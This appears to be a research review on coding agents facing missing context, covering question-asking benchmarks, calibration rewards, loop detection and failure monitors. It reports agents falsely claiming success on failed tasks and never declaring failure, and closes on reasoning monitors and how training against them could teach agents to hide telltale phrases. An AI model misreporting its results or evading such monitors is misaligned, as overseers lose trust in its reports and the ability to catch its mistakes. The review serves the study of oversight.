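An instruction that is missing a constraint looks complete, unlike one that is missing a goal. Agents finished these tasks as often as the complete ones and broke the unstated rule in 95% of runs. Answers to their questions would have raised the share of runs that obeyed the constraints from 4.7% to an estimated 9.4%, which suggests that they asked in roughly 5% to 10% of these runs. The missing-fact explanation fits these runs well. It would be harsh to call them all failures to notice, because in general nobody can ask about a rule they have no reason to suspect. Some of the rules protected private data, though,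 and a careful person might have checked first in those cases.

How often agents asked also depended on the harness. They asked in 26.6% of incomplete tasks in a harness called NullClaw, and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three.

### Gaps that an agent can fill

These benchmarks are weak evidence of how often a missing detail causes trouble in ordinary work, because researchers choose the details for the trouble they cause. Trinh and colleagues rejected any blocker whose answer an agent could find in the repository or guess. They ruled out defaults such as three retries or port 8080, because an experienced developer would choose them without asking. They also kept only tasks that models passed at most 5% of the time without help. Claude's fall from 69.1% to 9.4% shows how it handles gaps that only a person can fill, but many everyday gaps can be filled without asking anyone. The short issues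 in *Ambig-SWE* are also vaguer than most real ones, which more often include code, error messages or steps to reproduce the bug.

Pu and colleagues tested whether missing information mattered by removing it from tasks and having agents attempt each task several times. They called a gap benign if the agents reliably succeeded anyway. For their final set, they selected 100 incomplete versions of SWE-bench Pro tasks: 35 with benign gaps, 34 with mixed results and 31 that the agents failed every time.

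On this set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 79% of the tasks when it couldn't ask questions, compared with 96% on the complete originals. When it could ask, it did so in 11% of runs, and its overall pass rate did not improve. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs, and its pass rate rose from 69% to 91%, about the same as its 88% on the originals. Sonnet failed some tasks that it might have passed if it had asked more often. But in a separate analysis of 280 runs in which GPT-5.2 asked something, a language model judged that it had asked too much in 38%.

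Whether a question is worthwhile depends on what a wrong guess would cost. If a guess is right with probability p, a wrong one costs W and a question costs Q, asking pays when

(1 − p) × W > Q.

Suppose a question takes ten minutes of someone's time. The agent should never ask about the wording of a log message if a mistake would take five minutes to fix. It should ask about a tax rate if a wrong one would mean twenty hours of correcting invoices, unless it is more than 99% sure. Between these cases, the agent can often make an assumption and state it in its report, which takes the developer a few seconds to read. Stating the assumption doesn't improve the agent's pass rate or Ask-F1.

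The rule needs a good estimate of p, but agents usually overestimated their own success by a wide margin. An agent that applied the rule perfectly with similarly inflated estimates would still ask too rarely.

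## How to make agents flag missing context

An agent should ask when guessing would take more time on average than asking, counting the time to fix wrong guesses. Suppose a question takes 15 minutes of a colleague's time and removes the risk of error, while a wrong guess takes 60 minutes to fix. The agent should then ask when the chance of a wrong guess is above 25%.

But the agent can only use its own estimate of that chance. If it puts the chance of error at 10%, it expects to lose six minutes by guessing, so it doesn't ask. If the true chance is 60%, guessing loses 36 minutes on average, 21 more than asking. The agent's rule is sound, but overconfidence stops the agent from asking. Errors this large are realistic. Some of the agents Kaddour and colleagues tested predicted 77% success and achieved 22%. An agent with those figures would put its risk of error at 23%, just under the threshold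 for asking, when the real risk is 78%.

An agent asks too much if it overestimates the risk of error or how much it will learn by asking. If only half of its questions get a useful answer, asking is worthwhile only when the chance of error is above 50%, and an agent that still uses a 25% threshold will waste people's time. An instruction to ask about everything can also cause over-asking. Suppose an agent meets 100 gaps, 20 with a 60% chance of error and 80 with a 5% chance. If it asks about only the 20 risky ones, the team loses 540 minutes, including the time lost to occasional mistakes on the rest. The team loses 960 minutes if the agent never asks and 1,500 if it always asks, so telling this agent to ask about everything would leave the team worse off than if it never asked.

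### Question tools and stronger instructions

The easiest remedy is to give the agent a way to ask for missing context and tell it to do so. Trinh, Luu and colleagues tested this for the AI data company Scale in *HiL-Dynamics* (May 2026), using tasks from HIL-BENCH. The agents were Codex with GPT-5.5, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, Google's Antigravity with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenCode with GLM-5.1.

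Codex, Claude Code and Antigravity have built-in question tools, and the researchers added one to OpenCode. Agents hardly used any of these tools with the default instructions. Some harnesses strongly discourage or prevent questions once the agent moves from planning to writing code, although most of the blockers in HIL-BENCH become apparent only during the work. The escalation tool in ImpasseBench had a much larger effect, but error messages showed those agents that they were blocked.

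The researchers then added detailed instructions on when and how to ask, repeated the guidance in the system prompt, and gave every agent a custom question tool. All the agents asked much more often, and those with a built-in tool made better use of the custom one. The table shows the share of tasks that an agent passed in at least one of three attempts.

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| **Default setup** | 7% | 3% |
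| **Stronger duty to ask, with a ban on inference** | 53% | 12% |
| **Best setup** | 53% | 15% |

The original instructions let an agent skip a question if it believed it could find the answer in the code. The new instructions banned such inference with the words "even implicit answers from the codebase are not good enough". This change raised Claude Code's pass rate by 22%, which must be a relative gain because the rate never exceeded 15%. It did not help Codex, which was already asking about as often as it could.

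To test a stronger duty to ask, the researchers kept the ban and told the agent that it "MUST ask" or it would fail the task. Codex then asked 4.7 questions per attempt, up from 0.5, while Claude Code asked only 0.9 more. Trinh and colleagues conclude that Codex responds to orders, while Claude Code relies more on what it can infer from the code. They also found that instructions that work well in one harness can lower the pass rate in another.

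The 46-point gain for Codex probably doesn't come from the instruction to ask alone. The 7% score appears to come from the default setup, which also lacked the custom tool and the other instructions. The default setup may itself have lowered the model's score. On HIL-BENCH's software leaderboard, which used a simpler research harness, GPT-5.5 passed 32% and Opus 4.7 passed 15%. If the tasks were the same, tuning raised Codex well above its model's leaderboard score but only brought Claude Code back to its model's score.

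HIL-BENCH also favours the ban, because its annotators removed any blocker that the code could resolve. In an ordinary repository, the ban would produce questions that a quick search could answer. *SWE-Clar* (2026) uses softer wording, telling the agent that the code's existing behaviour is "evidence, not proof" of what the client wants. Because the benchmark has no fully specified tasks, these results don't show how many needless questions the same instructions would cause.

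Another option is to separate finding missing information from writing the code, as *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) does. Its system solved 69.4% of a version of SWE-bench Verified with details removed, compared with 70.8% for an agent that had the full issues, and it asked more on harder tasks. *CONTRA* (2026) objects that such methods still leave the model to decide whether to ask and often miss necessary questions. It collects many possible questions and keeps those whose answers would change what the program does. With a limit of five questions, it found the right ones more reliably than *Ask or Assume?*, using GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both results can be true, because an agent can miss a question and still solve the issue by guessing well.

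### Training a model to ask what matters

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (April 2026) described CLARITI, a small model trained to ask the questions most likely to help a coding agent. The training run on HIL-BENCH rewarded questions that addressed a planted blocker. CLARITI's reward also depends on how useful each kind of information is and whether a user is likely to have it.

To measure how useful the information is, the researchers sorted it into six kinds: error messages and other signs of what goes wrong, expected behaviour, implementation details, steps to reproduce the bug, software versions, and outside references. They had GPT-5 rewrite issues from SWE-bench Verified with one to three kinds removed, then ran an agent based on Seed OSS 36B on 700 of these versions. It succeeded on 23.7% of them, compared with 43.8% of the full issues.

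They then divided the credit for success using Shapley values, a method from game theory. The Shapley value of a piece of information is the average improvement from adding it, across every order in which the pieces could be added. Suppose an agent solves 20% of issues with no extra information, 40% with the error message, 26% with the version number and 50% with both. The error message adds 20 points if it comes first and 24 if it comes second, so its value is 22. The version number adds 6 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so its value is 8. The two values add up to the total gain of 30 points.

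For the real data, the weights come from a statistical model that predicts success from the kinds of information present. Error information had the highest weight, at 0.34 out of 1, followed by implementation details (0.18) and versions (0.16). Expected behaviour had a weight of 0.11. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the order is only a rough guide.

The researchers also argue that users most often omit information of modest value. They write that expected behaviour is missing from 65% of badly specified issues and error information from 33%, but their table has these two figures the other way round. If the table is right, users most often omit error information, which matters most, and the argument is much weaker.

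The reward scores a set of questions in four stages:

1. **Non-redundancy:** the share of questions that the issue doesn't already answer.
2. **Diversity:** the share that don't resemble one another or stock questions asked about other issues.
3. **Answerability:** the share whose answers appear in the full issue, which stands in for what a user would know.
4. **Relevance:** the average weight of the kinds of information requested.

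The final reward is the average of the four:

r = ¼ (r_non-redundancy + r_diversity + r_answerability + r_relevance).

A set of questions that fails a stage gets no reward and doesn't reach the later stages. Without this rule, a model could earn points for answerability by reading that a build fails with exit code 1 and then asking for the exit code. Training didn't reward solved issues directly because that would have required a full agent run for every set of questions.

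Qwen3 8B was trained on 3,000 example sets of questions, then trained with the reward on 1,000 further issues. In the final test, each model asked its questions about 250 incomplete issues before work on them began. GPT-5 played the user, and the same Seed OSS agent wrote the code.

| Who asked the questions | Issues solved | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody** | 22.4% | 0 |
| **Qwen3 8B after the examples only** | 24.2% | 1.5 |
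| **CLARITI trained without answerability** | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| **GPT-5 nano** | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| **CLARITI trained without relevance** | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| **GPT-5** | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| **CLARITI** | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| **Nobody, with the full issue** | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI recovered three quarters of the performance the agent lost when information was missing. Its lead over GPT-5 was only three issues, so its main advantage is that it asked 41% fewer questions. About 26% of its questions concerned error information, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. On one issue where all of GPT-5's questions were unanswerable, CLARITI asked none.

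Fine-tuning a model on examples added less than two points, so getting it to ask questions isn't enough. In *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025), this kind of fine-tuning raised the share of responses that asked a question to 64% on short programming problems, but only 52% counted as good questions.

Even CLARITI's questions were answerable only about 37% of the time, so a real user would often have to say "I don't know". CLARITI also asks only once, before anyone has explored the code, so it can't ask about gaps found later. The final test contained no complete issues, so it doesn't show how often CLARITI would ask when nothing was missing.

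### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Training can also target the estimate that misled the agent in the opening example. Telling a reviewer to look for bugs lowers inflated estimates, but it barely helped GPT-5.2-Codex tell good patches from bad ones. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead made the accuracy of a model's stated confidence part of its reward during reinforcement learning. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and receives

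R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The subtracted term is the Brier score for a single answer.

Suppose a patch has a 40% chance of being correct. Ordinary training gives it an average reward of 0.40, whatever the model's stated confidence. Under the new formula, the average reward is −0.09 if the stated confidence is 90% and 0.16 if it is 40%. When the stated confidence matches the chance of success, the average reward is the square of that chance, so a patch with a 70% chance gets 0.49. The model therefore still does best by finding the patch most likely to work, as Damani and colleagues prove.

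The choice of penalty matters because a model could get a perfect confidence score by writing a patch that is sure to fail and saying so. With the penalty used here, that earns zero, less than the 0.16 for a patch that the model honestly reports has a 40% chance of working. With a logarithmic penalty, another common way to score forecasts, the 40% patch would earn −0.27, so deliberate failure would earn a higher reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that badly designed confidence rewards lower accuracy in practice, mostly on harder questions.

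Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on trivia questions that require facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. Calibration error was 0.03 with their method and 0.37 with ordinary training, while AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69 and accuracy hardly changed (63.0% to 62.1%). On six other sets of questions, calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for ordinary training. The model had learned to lower its confidence when it might not have the facts it needed, which is encouraging for flagging missing context, but none of the tests involved code.

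Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) did test the method on code in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, using Qwen3-8B to write single programs. The table shows results on LiveCodeBench v5.

| Training | Programs correct | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary reward** | 32.0% | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| **Damani and colleagues' reward** | 26.7% | 0.23 | 0.79 |
| **Separate rewards for program and confidence** | 31.4% | 0.22 | 0.80 |

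The proof describes the best possible response to the reward, which a model may not learn in a limited number of training steps, so it is consistent with the loss of accuracy in the second row. Ma and colleagues attribute the loss to using one reward for the whole response, because a penalty for overconfidence then also disrupts how the model writes programs. Their method, in the last row, rewards the program only for being correct and the confidence only for being accurate.

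One training method sets the target for a model's confidence partly by whether its program was correct and partly by how many of eight attempts at the same task succeeded. This combination makes training more stable, but the success rate teaches the model how hard the task is, not whether a particular attempt went wrong. A newer method, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning, which might suit agents better because they can become uncertain halfway through a job.

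Neither Damani and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues trained an agent that edits a repository, so the evidence on code is limited to short programs. Their rewards also don't train a model to ask for missing context. If the model reports its confidence honestly, even an answer that is very likely wrong earns at least zero on average, so the reward gives no incentive to withhold it. A harness would still have to compare the stated confidence with a threshold and send a question when the confidence is too low.

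### Trying again when uncertain

An uncertain agent can also redo a step without involving anyone. Almeida, Dasari and colleagues tried this on SWE-rebench, a set of real repository tasks, in a 2026 workshop paper, *Uncertainty-Aware Self-Correction for Coding Agents*. Their system estimates the uncertainty of each step from signals available through the model's API, weights each kind of action differently, and carries the total forward through the run. When uncertainty is high, the agent generates the step again.

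This raised the share of tasks that GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 solved on the first attempt by up to 15.6 percentage points, but runs took 1.2 to 3 times as long. Average uncertainty also fell by 6% to 20%. That is weak evidence of better work, because replacing the most uncertain steps would lower the average even if the new steps were no better.

*When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite, although the two papers share three authors. In its experiments, models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters wrote single functions. A probe estimated the uncertainty of each finished function, and the model wrote a new version if the estimate was too high. This lowered the pass rate by 3 to 10 percentage points in five of six cases. The probe's estimates were only weakly related to correctness, so the model often replaced a working function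 with a more random one that failed.

Rewriting code until it passed its tests, with a limit of five attempts, raised the pass rate by 6 to 26 points. The final score seems to come from the same tests. If so, much of the gain comes from extra attempts with access to those tests. Rakasi and colleagues suggest using uncertainty to decide when to run resource-intensive tests rather than to replace them.

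The results may differ because of model size or because of how much each system redid, a single step or a whole function. Either way, retrying can't supply a fact the agent doesn't have. In the invoice case, an agent that always guesses 20% would not trigger a retry, and one whose guesses vary might settle on a guess that looks more certain.

### Stating an assumption instead of asking

An agent can also make its best guess and note the assumption in its report. Suppose the note takes one minute to read, and a reader who spots a wrong assumption can correct it in ten minutes instead of 60. The table gives the average time lost, in minutes, with the other figures as in the opening example.

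| Response | 10% chance of error | 60% chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| **Guess silently** | 6 | 36 |
| **State the assumption; the reader spots 80% of errors** | 3 | 13 |
| **State the assumption; the reader spots 30% of errors** | 5.5 | 28 |
| **Ask** | 15 | 15 |

When the reader is attentive, stating the assumption is the best choice at both levels of risk. It also makes overconfidence less harmful. The agent's 10% estimate of its risk was well below the 25% threshold for asking, but a note to an attentive reader is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 2.5%. For risky guesses, asking is better if the reader is less attentive or if a mistake would take effect before anyone reads the report, as with an invoice that goes out the same night.

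A third possibility is for the agent to return partial work and mark whatever depends on the missing fact as incomplete or unverified. If the agent in the invoice case left out the old accounts, the finance department would still have to supply the rates, but nobody would receive a wrong invoice in the meantime. This works less well when the rest of the code depends on the missing fact.

There is much better evidence on asking questions than on stating assumptions or marking work as unverified. Researchers have measured how questions affect coding agents' success, and Li and colleagues also measured how quickly agents get the facts they need. GPT-5-Coder took an average of 1.5 turns to obtain each missing requirement that it recovered, and Qwen2.5-Coder took 2.4. The evidence on stated assumptions is mostly about how often agents make them. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), for example,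 sorts research agents' replies by whether they asked, stated an assumption and proceeded, or showed no sign of noticing a gap. ImpasseBench recorded how often agents marked blocked work as unverified, but not how much time that saved the person who took over.

In the closest comparison, *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026), agents set up engineering design problems and marked which values they had assumed. Letting them ask questions corrected all six remaining misreadings of the briefs, but also led to 45 questions about tasks that were already complete. Limiting questions to the marked values eliminated the needless ones, but three correct results were lost because the agents didn't ask about some of the values they had marked. A list of assumptions may therefore be more useful if the harness checks it and sends the questions itself.

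None of these responses helps with a gap that the agent hasn't noticed. Because agents rarely ask about unstated limits, Huang and colleagues advise users to state those limits before handing over a task. A user might say that the agent may read a report but not open the records behind it. The researchers haven't tested this advice, and it covers only the limits that the user thinks to mention.

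## Detecting a lost agent from outside

Coding agents overestimate their success, and asking them to review their own work often doesn't help. A developer could instead detect a lost agent from outside, using tests, a rule applied to its actions, or a second model. A test checks what the code does, regardless of how the agent rates it. A rule takes almost no compute to run. A second model didn't write the patch, so it avoids the bias that Khullar and colleagues found when models rated patches in the conversation that produced them.

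*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason not to rely on the agent. In August 2026, the team ran an agent based on Qwen3.7-plus on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday desktop work. The agent failed 71 tasks and claimed success in 64 of them. It had a tool for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls. It was not a coding agent, but one that operates desktop programs by reading screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard.

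Tests catch only the errors they cover. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) examines 12 tasks that none of 19 coding agents solved, though each needed only a small change to one file. The best agent found the right file every time. In ten tasks, it changed the code in the wrong place, usually where the symptom appeared instead of where the cause was. These patches passed the agents' own tests and failed only the benchmark's hidden tests. A team rarely has such tests for an unfixed bug. In the invoice case, anyone able to write the decisive test would already know about the finance ledger.

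### Loop detection

A simple rule can catch an agent that keeps repeating itself:

1. After each step, the harness writes the action and its arguments in a standard form and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that is always the same for the same input.
2. It adds the hash to a list of the last N hashes and drops the oldest.
3. It counts how often the newest hash appears in the list.
4. If the count reaches k, it interrupts the agent by adding a message, ending the run or calling a person.

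With N = 20 and k = 3, an agent that runs the same install command at steps 8, 11 and 15 would trigger the rule at step 15.

A rule that counts repeated commands has to allow for normal repetition, since a careful agent runs the same tests after every edit. The harness could hash the output along with the command, so that a repeat counts only if the result is also the same. But then the same error with a new timestamp would count as a different result. Small changes to the command also defeat the rule. In ImpasseBench, most of Kimi's calls to a dead sandbox repeated earlier ones exactly and few of Haiku's did, so the rule would catch Kimi much sooner.

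Kumar and colleagues tried a rule based on sequences of three actions instead of single ones. It flagged a run if the same sequence occurred at least three times over more than 40 steps and at most 8 of the last 20 actions were new. The rule agreed with a manual review on 12 of 15 long runs. It flagged legitimate repetitive work, such as formatting table cells one at a time, and missed agents that rotated through different wrong approaches without repeating a sequence.

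Changing the numbers can't fix both problems, because a stricter rule misses more loops and a looser one interrupts more legitimate work. The researchers conclude that a loop detector also needs some measure of progress, such as changes to files. For a coding agent, that measure could be the number of failing tests.

### Adding up weak signals

The monitor that Kumar and colleagues built combines six signals, including the number of tokens the agent writes, unexpected changes on the screen and phrases such as "not working". At each step t, it turns them into a risk score Sₜ and updates a running total:

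Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Sₜ − 0.5).

The detector raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, which was about 17 in one setting. A step that scores 1.5 adds one point, and a step that scores zero subtracts half a point. At that threshold, about 17 steps in a row that each score 1.5 trigger the alarm, but a single one does not.

The researchers set the threshold using successful runs only, to keep the false alarm rate below a chosen limit. With that rate limited to 10%, the monitor caught 30 of the 71 failures, typically 31 steps before the end, and wrongly flagged 19 of the 290 successes. With a limit of 20%, it caught 43 failures and flagged 46 successes, so more than half of its alarms were false. The monitor caught none of the failures in media-player and document tasks, where agents typically finished quickly and confidently. It would probably miss the agent in the invoice case for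 the same reason.

An alarm's usefulness depends on how it is acted on. Stopping every run when the alarm went off, at a threshold that flagged 10% of successful runs, would have saved 28.3% of the tokens but cut the share of tasks solved from 80.3% to 72.3%. The researchers also reran 70 of the failed tasks, calling in Claude Opus 5 when the alarm went off. This solved 23 tasks and used Opus on only 38. Having Opus do the planning on all 70 also solved 23. A second attempt without Opus might have solved some of these tasks, since agents' results vary from run to run.

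When the researchers applied the monitor to runs planned by the stronger model, the false alarm rate tripled, so a team would have to reset the threshold whenever it changed models.

### A rule backed by a model

Repeated errors alone are an unreliable sign that a coding agent is lost. Li, Xu and colleagues examined 60 runs on SWE-bench tasks in *TokenEconomizer* (October 2026). The same error came up more than once in nine of the ten failed runs, but also in 36 of the 50 successful ones. A harness that stopped at the first repeated error would have ended nearly three quarters of the successful runs.

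Their system therefore normally uses a rule only to decide when to consult a model. The rule triggers on repeated errors, many errors close together, or a run much longer than earlier successful runs in the same repository. The model then reads a summary of recent actions and judges whether the agent is stuck or still making progress. If the model is confident that the agent is stuck, the system sends the agent a summary of its actions and asks it to try something else. It ends the run only if the pattern returns and the model again finds the agent stuck. However, if a run goes far over its expected length and shows several signs of stalling at once, the system ends it without the model's agreement.

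The system cut costs by 18.4% to 30.9% across five combinations of agent and model, including Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of tasks solved rose in four of the five and fell by one percentage point in the other. The system also removes tools the agent doesn't use and gives it short notes about the repository, so the savings don't come from loop detection alone.

The design depends on the second model's judgement. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models to diagnose failed runs from the complete record. The best model working alone, GPT-5.1, attributed the failure correctly in only 18.15% of cases. Deciding whether an agent is stuck should be easier than naming one of ten types of failure, so a model that is poor at diagnosis may still be useful for that.

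### Predicting failure from part of a run

Researchers can also train a classifier on finished runs, labelled by whether they succeeded, to estimate the risk that a run in progress will fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) cites the reported results of two such systems. FailFast–RestartSmart restarts unpromising runs and saves 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. EarlyEval cuts the number of steps by 13% to 26% and predicts outcomes with 89% to 97% accuracy.

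A trained classifier can be far cheaper than a second large model. *When Evidence is Sparse* (Baidya, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents one for conversations and tool-using agents, though not for coding, that cost less than a thousandth as much per decision as prompting GPT-5.2. But useful evidence may come late in a run. Three language models rated only 5% to 11% of the turns in failed runs as highly relevant to the failure. On average, the first such turn came between 59% and 84% of the way through the run, depending on the dataset.

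### Hard tasks and failing runs

In October 2026, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues argued that these predictors may mostly recognise hard tasks rather than runs that are going wrong. Researchers usually test a predictor on runs of many tasks and report its AUROC, which here is the chance that a random failed run gets a higher risk score than a random successful one. A predictor can score well on that test without looking at the runs, by giving higher risk scores to harder tasks.

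Their example uses two real tasks from Django, a web framework. The agent tried each task ten times, and solved one nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor gives every run of the easy task a risk of 0.1 and every run of the hard task a risk of 0.9. There are ten failures and ten successes, which make 100 pairs:

- In 81 pairs, the failure comes from the hard task and the success from the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly.
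- In one pair it is the other way round, so the predictor is wrong.
- In 18 pairs, both runs are of the same task and have the same risk score. Each of these ties counts as half.

The AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90, which looks excellent. Among runs of the same task, it is exactly 0.50.

With more tasks, the problem gets worse. If w is the share of pairs that come from the same task and model, then

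AUROC (all pairs) = w × AUROC (same task) + (1 − w) × AUROC (different tasks).

In the example, w is 18%. In the benchmarks that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, it was below 0.07%, so a predictor that went from guessing to perfectly telling apart runs of the same task would raise its overall AUROC by less than 0.0004.

The researchers then measured both figures on benchmarks where agents had tried the same tasks several times.

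| Predictor | AUROC, all runs | AUROC, runs of the same task |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3 agents, after 2 turns** | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| **Llama 3 agents, after 5 turns** | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| **Llama 3 agents, after 10 turns** | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| **Llama 3 agents, after 20 turns** | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| **Qwen3-Coder agent, after 2 to 20 turns** | 0.66–0.67 | 0.49–0.50 |
| **EarlyEval on the Qwen3-Coder runs, before the agent acts** | up to 0.72 | 0.50 |
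| **EarlyEval on the Qwen3-Coder runs, at the end** | up to 0.77 | below 0.58 |
| **Past failure rate of the task, for Llama 3 agents** | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The last predictor uses no information from the run, yet it has the highest overall AUROC. The researchers tested EarlyEval but not FailFast–RestartSmart. The latter may be less affected because it is trained partly on successful and failed runs of the same task and raises no alarms in the first 20 steps.

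Activations from early in a run predicted its outcome no better. The researchers trained probes on the models' activations after one to ten turns, using coding runs that Silva and colleagues had recorded, with ten attempts at each task. When they compared runs of the same task, the average AUROC was 0.51 for both models. This is consistent with the higher figures of Silva and colleagues, because their probes judged the current state of the code throughout the run, while these predicted the final result from the opening turns.

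The signal was stronger in weaker models. Across 17 models on another benchmark, the AUROC among runs of the same task was 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.5 for the two strongest. A monitor that works on today's agents may therefore work less well on future, more capable ones.

Some published results are also inflated because researchers checked runs at a fixed fraction of their length, such as a quarter of the way through. The cut-off point reveals the run's final length, which nobody knows while the run is still going. Using such a cut-off raised the AUROC of one reconstructed monitor from 0.57 to 0.63.

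Recognising hard tasks is still useful for deciding how to allocate a token budget. The researchers used recorded runs to simulate a Qwen agent with a fixed budget of 2 million tokens. Taking tasks in turn solved 53, while favouring those with a high estimated chance of success per token solved 162. In further simulations with a second model, Laguna-XS.2, adding a monitor that ended risky runs early did not help. Ending runs early helped only when the monitor's AUROC among runs of the same task reached 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget. The early monitors they tested had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.55.

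That requirement applies to a system meant to solve as many tasks as possible, which loses a success whenever it stops a good run. A monitor that only alerts a developer could be useful with a lower AUROC, because a false alarm would waste a few minutes of the developer's time but wouldn't lose a finished patch.

The objection also applies to the desktop monitor, which Kumar and colleagues tested on one run per task. Its risk estimate already had an AUROC of 0.69 before the agent took its first action towards the task, so the monitor was probably detecting, in part, how difficult the task was.

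### What a long run means

Run length is misleading for the same reason. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The agents used models up to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Every agent's failed runs were longer on average than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But when the researchers compared different agents on the same task, successful agents took more steps on average (44.0) than unsuccessful ones (39.6).

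Both results make sense if hard tasks take longer and better agents do more work on each task. A harness that stops long runs would therefore mostly stop runs on hard tasks, including ones that were about to succeed.

How agents used their steps was more informative. Agents that read more code before their first edit solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.68), as did those that spent more of their steps testing (0.50). Agents that made many edits in their first ten steps solved fewer (−0.78). Mehtiyev and Assunção suggest that a monitor could flag runs in which the agent starts editing too soon.

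That suggestion goes further than the evidence. The correlations compare different agents, and each agent behaved similarly on simple and complex tasks. A monitor that flags early edits might therefore flag nearly every run of a weak agent and hardly any of a strong one. It would help a team choose an agent, but it might not identify which of that agent's runs were failing. To test whether it could, researchers would have to compare early edits across repeated runs by the same agent on the same task.

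### When success becomes unlikely

A warning is most useful if it comes before the run is lost. In October 2026, Shen, Tang and colleagues measured when runs become lost in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They took 47 failed runs by an agent using Qwen3.6-27B on tasks that it solved only some of the time. They rebuilt the exact state of the repository at points along each run, restarted the agent many times from each point, and counted how often it succeeded, using an average of 331 restarts per run.

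In one run, the agent was fixing the spacing of subfigures in the plotting library Matplotlib. When the researchers restarted it after step 5, it succeeded in 9 of 32 attempts. When they restarted it after step 6, it failed all 32. Step 6 was a harmless search for a file, but the agent had decided that the problem was in a different class, and it kept to that idea.

The decisive step, where the chance of success fell most, came a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came at or before the agent's first edit. With a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, the median was 27%.

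After the first edit, 40 of the 47 runs showed an explicit failure signal, such as a failed test or an error message. In the researchers' data for individual runs, this signal came after the decisive step in 32 of the 40. In 23 of those 32, it also came after the point of no return, beyond which restarts almost never succeeded. Waiting for errors would therefore often be too late to save the attempt, though still early enough to prevent more wasted work or a false report of success.

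Part of this delay comes from the definitions. Shen and colleagues counted failure signals only after the first edit, because an agent reproducing a bug is supposed to see errors. The decisive step is also hard to locate. In 30 of the runs, the chance of success fell over several steps rather than at a single one. When the researchers simulated their method, it found the exact step only 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. The median is best read as evidence that many runs go wrong while the agent is still exploring.

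This fits with the poor results of early predictors. After ten steps, two runs of the same task can have the same number of searches and no errors, even though one agent has the right idea about the bug and the other does not, so counting actions can't tell them apart.

A second model could check the agent's diagnosis, but Shen and colleagues' results are discouraging. They asked GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3 to find the first mistake in each run. Only 7 of the models' 188 answers named the decisive step. Both GPT-6 models also reported a mistake in eight of ten successful runs.

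Restarting at the right moment helps. At the point measured as best, a fresh start succeeded in 39% of real attempts, compared with 26% for continuing. The researchers estimate that restarting wherever a model had marked a mistake would have lowered the success rate by 3 to 8 percentage points, partly because it would also have interrupted good runs. Finding the best restart points takes hundreds of runs, which is too many for a practical alarm, but researchers can use those points to test monitors that need less computation.

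### Monitors that read the agent's reasoning

An agent's written reasoning can reveal a wrong idea that its actions don't. As one signal, Kumar and colleagues used a list of phrases that suggest a change of plan. These phrases appeared in 83% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones, though failed runs were also 2.4 times as long. One agent wrote "Wait, I've been going in circles" and later reported that it was done. Strained coherence, in which an agent acknowledges a conflict but carries on without resolving it, is also visible only in the reasoning.

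These monitors work only if the agent writes down its reasoning and the text reflects what drives its actions. A monitor that searches for a list of phrases also depends on the model's language and style. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor. Developers could make the problem worse by training an agent to avoid setting off its monitor, because the agent might learn to drop the telltale phrases while making the same mistakes. Kumar and colleagues advise against ever training an agent this way.
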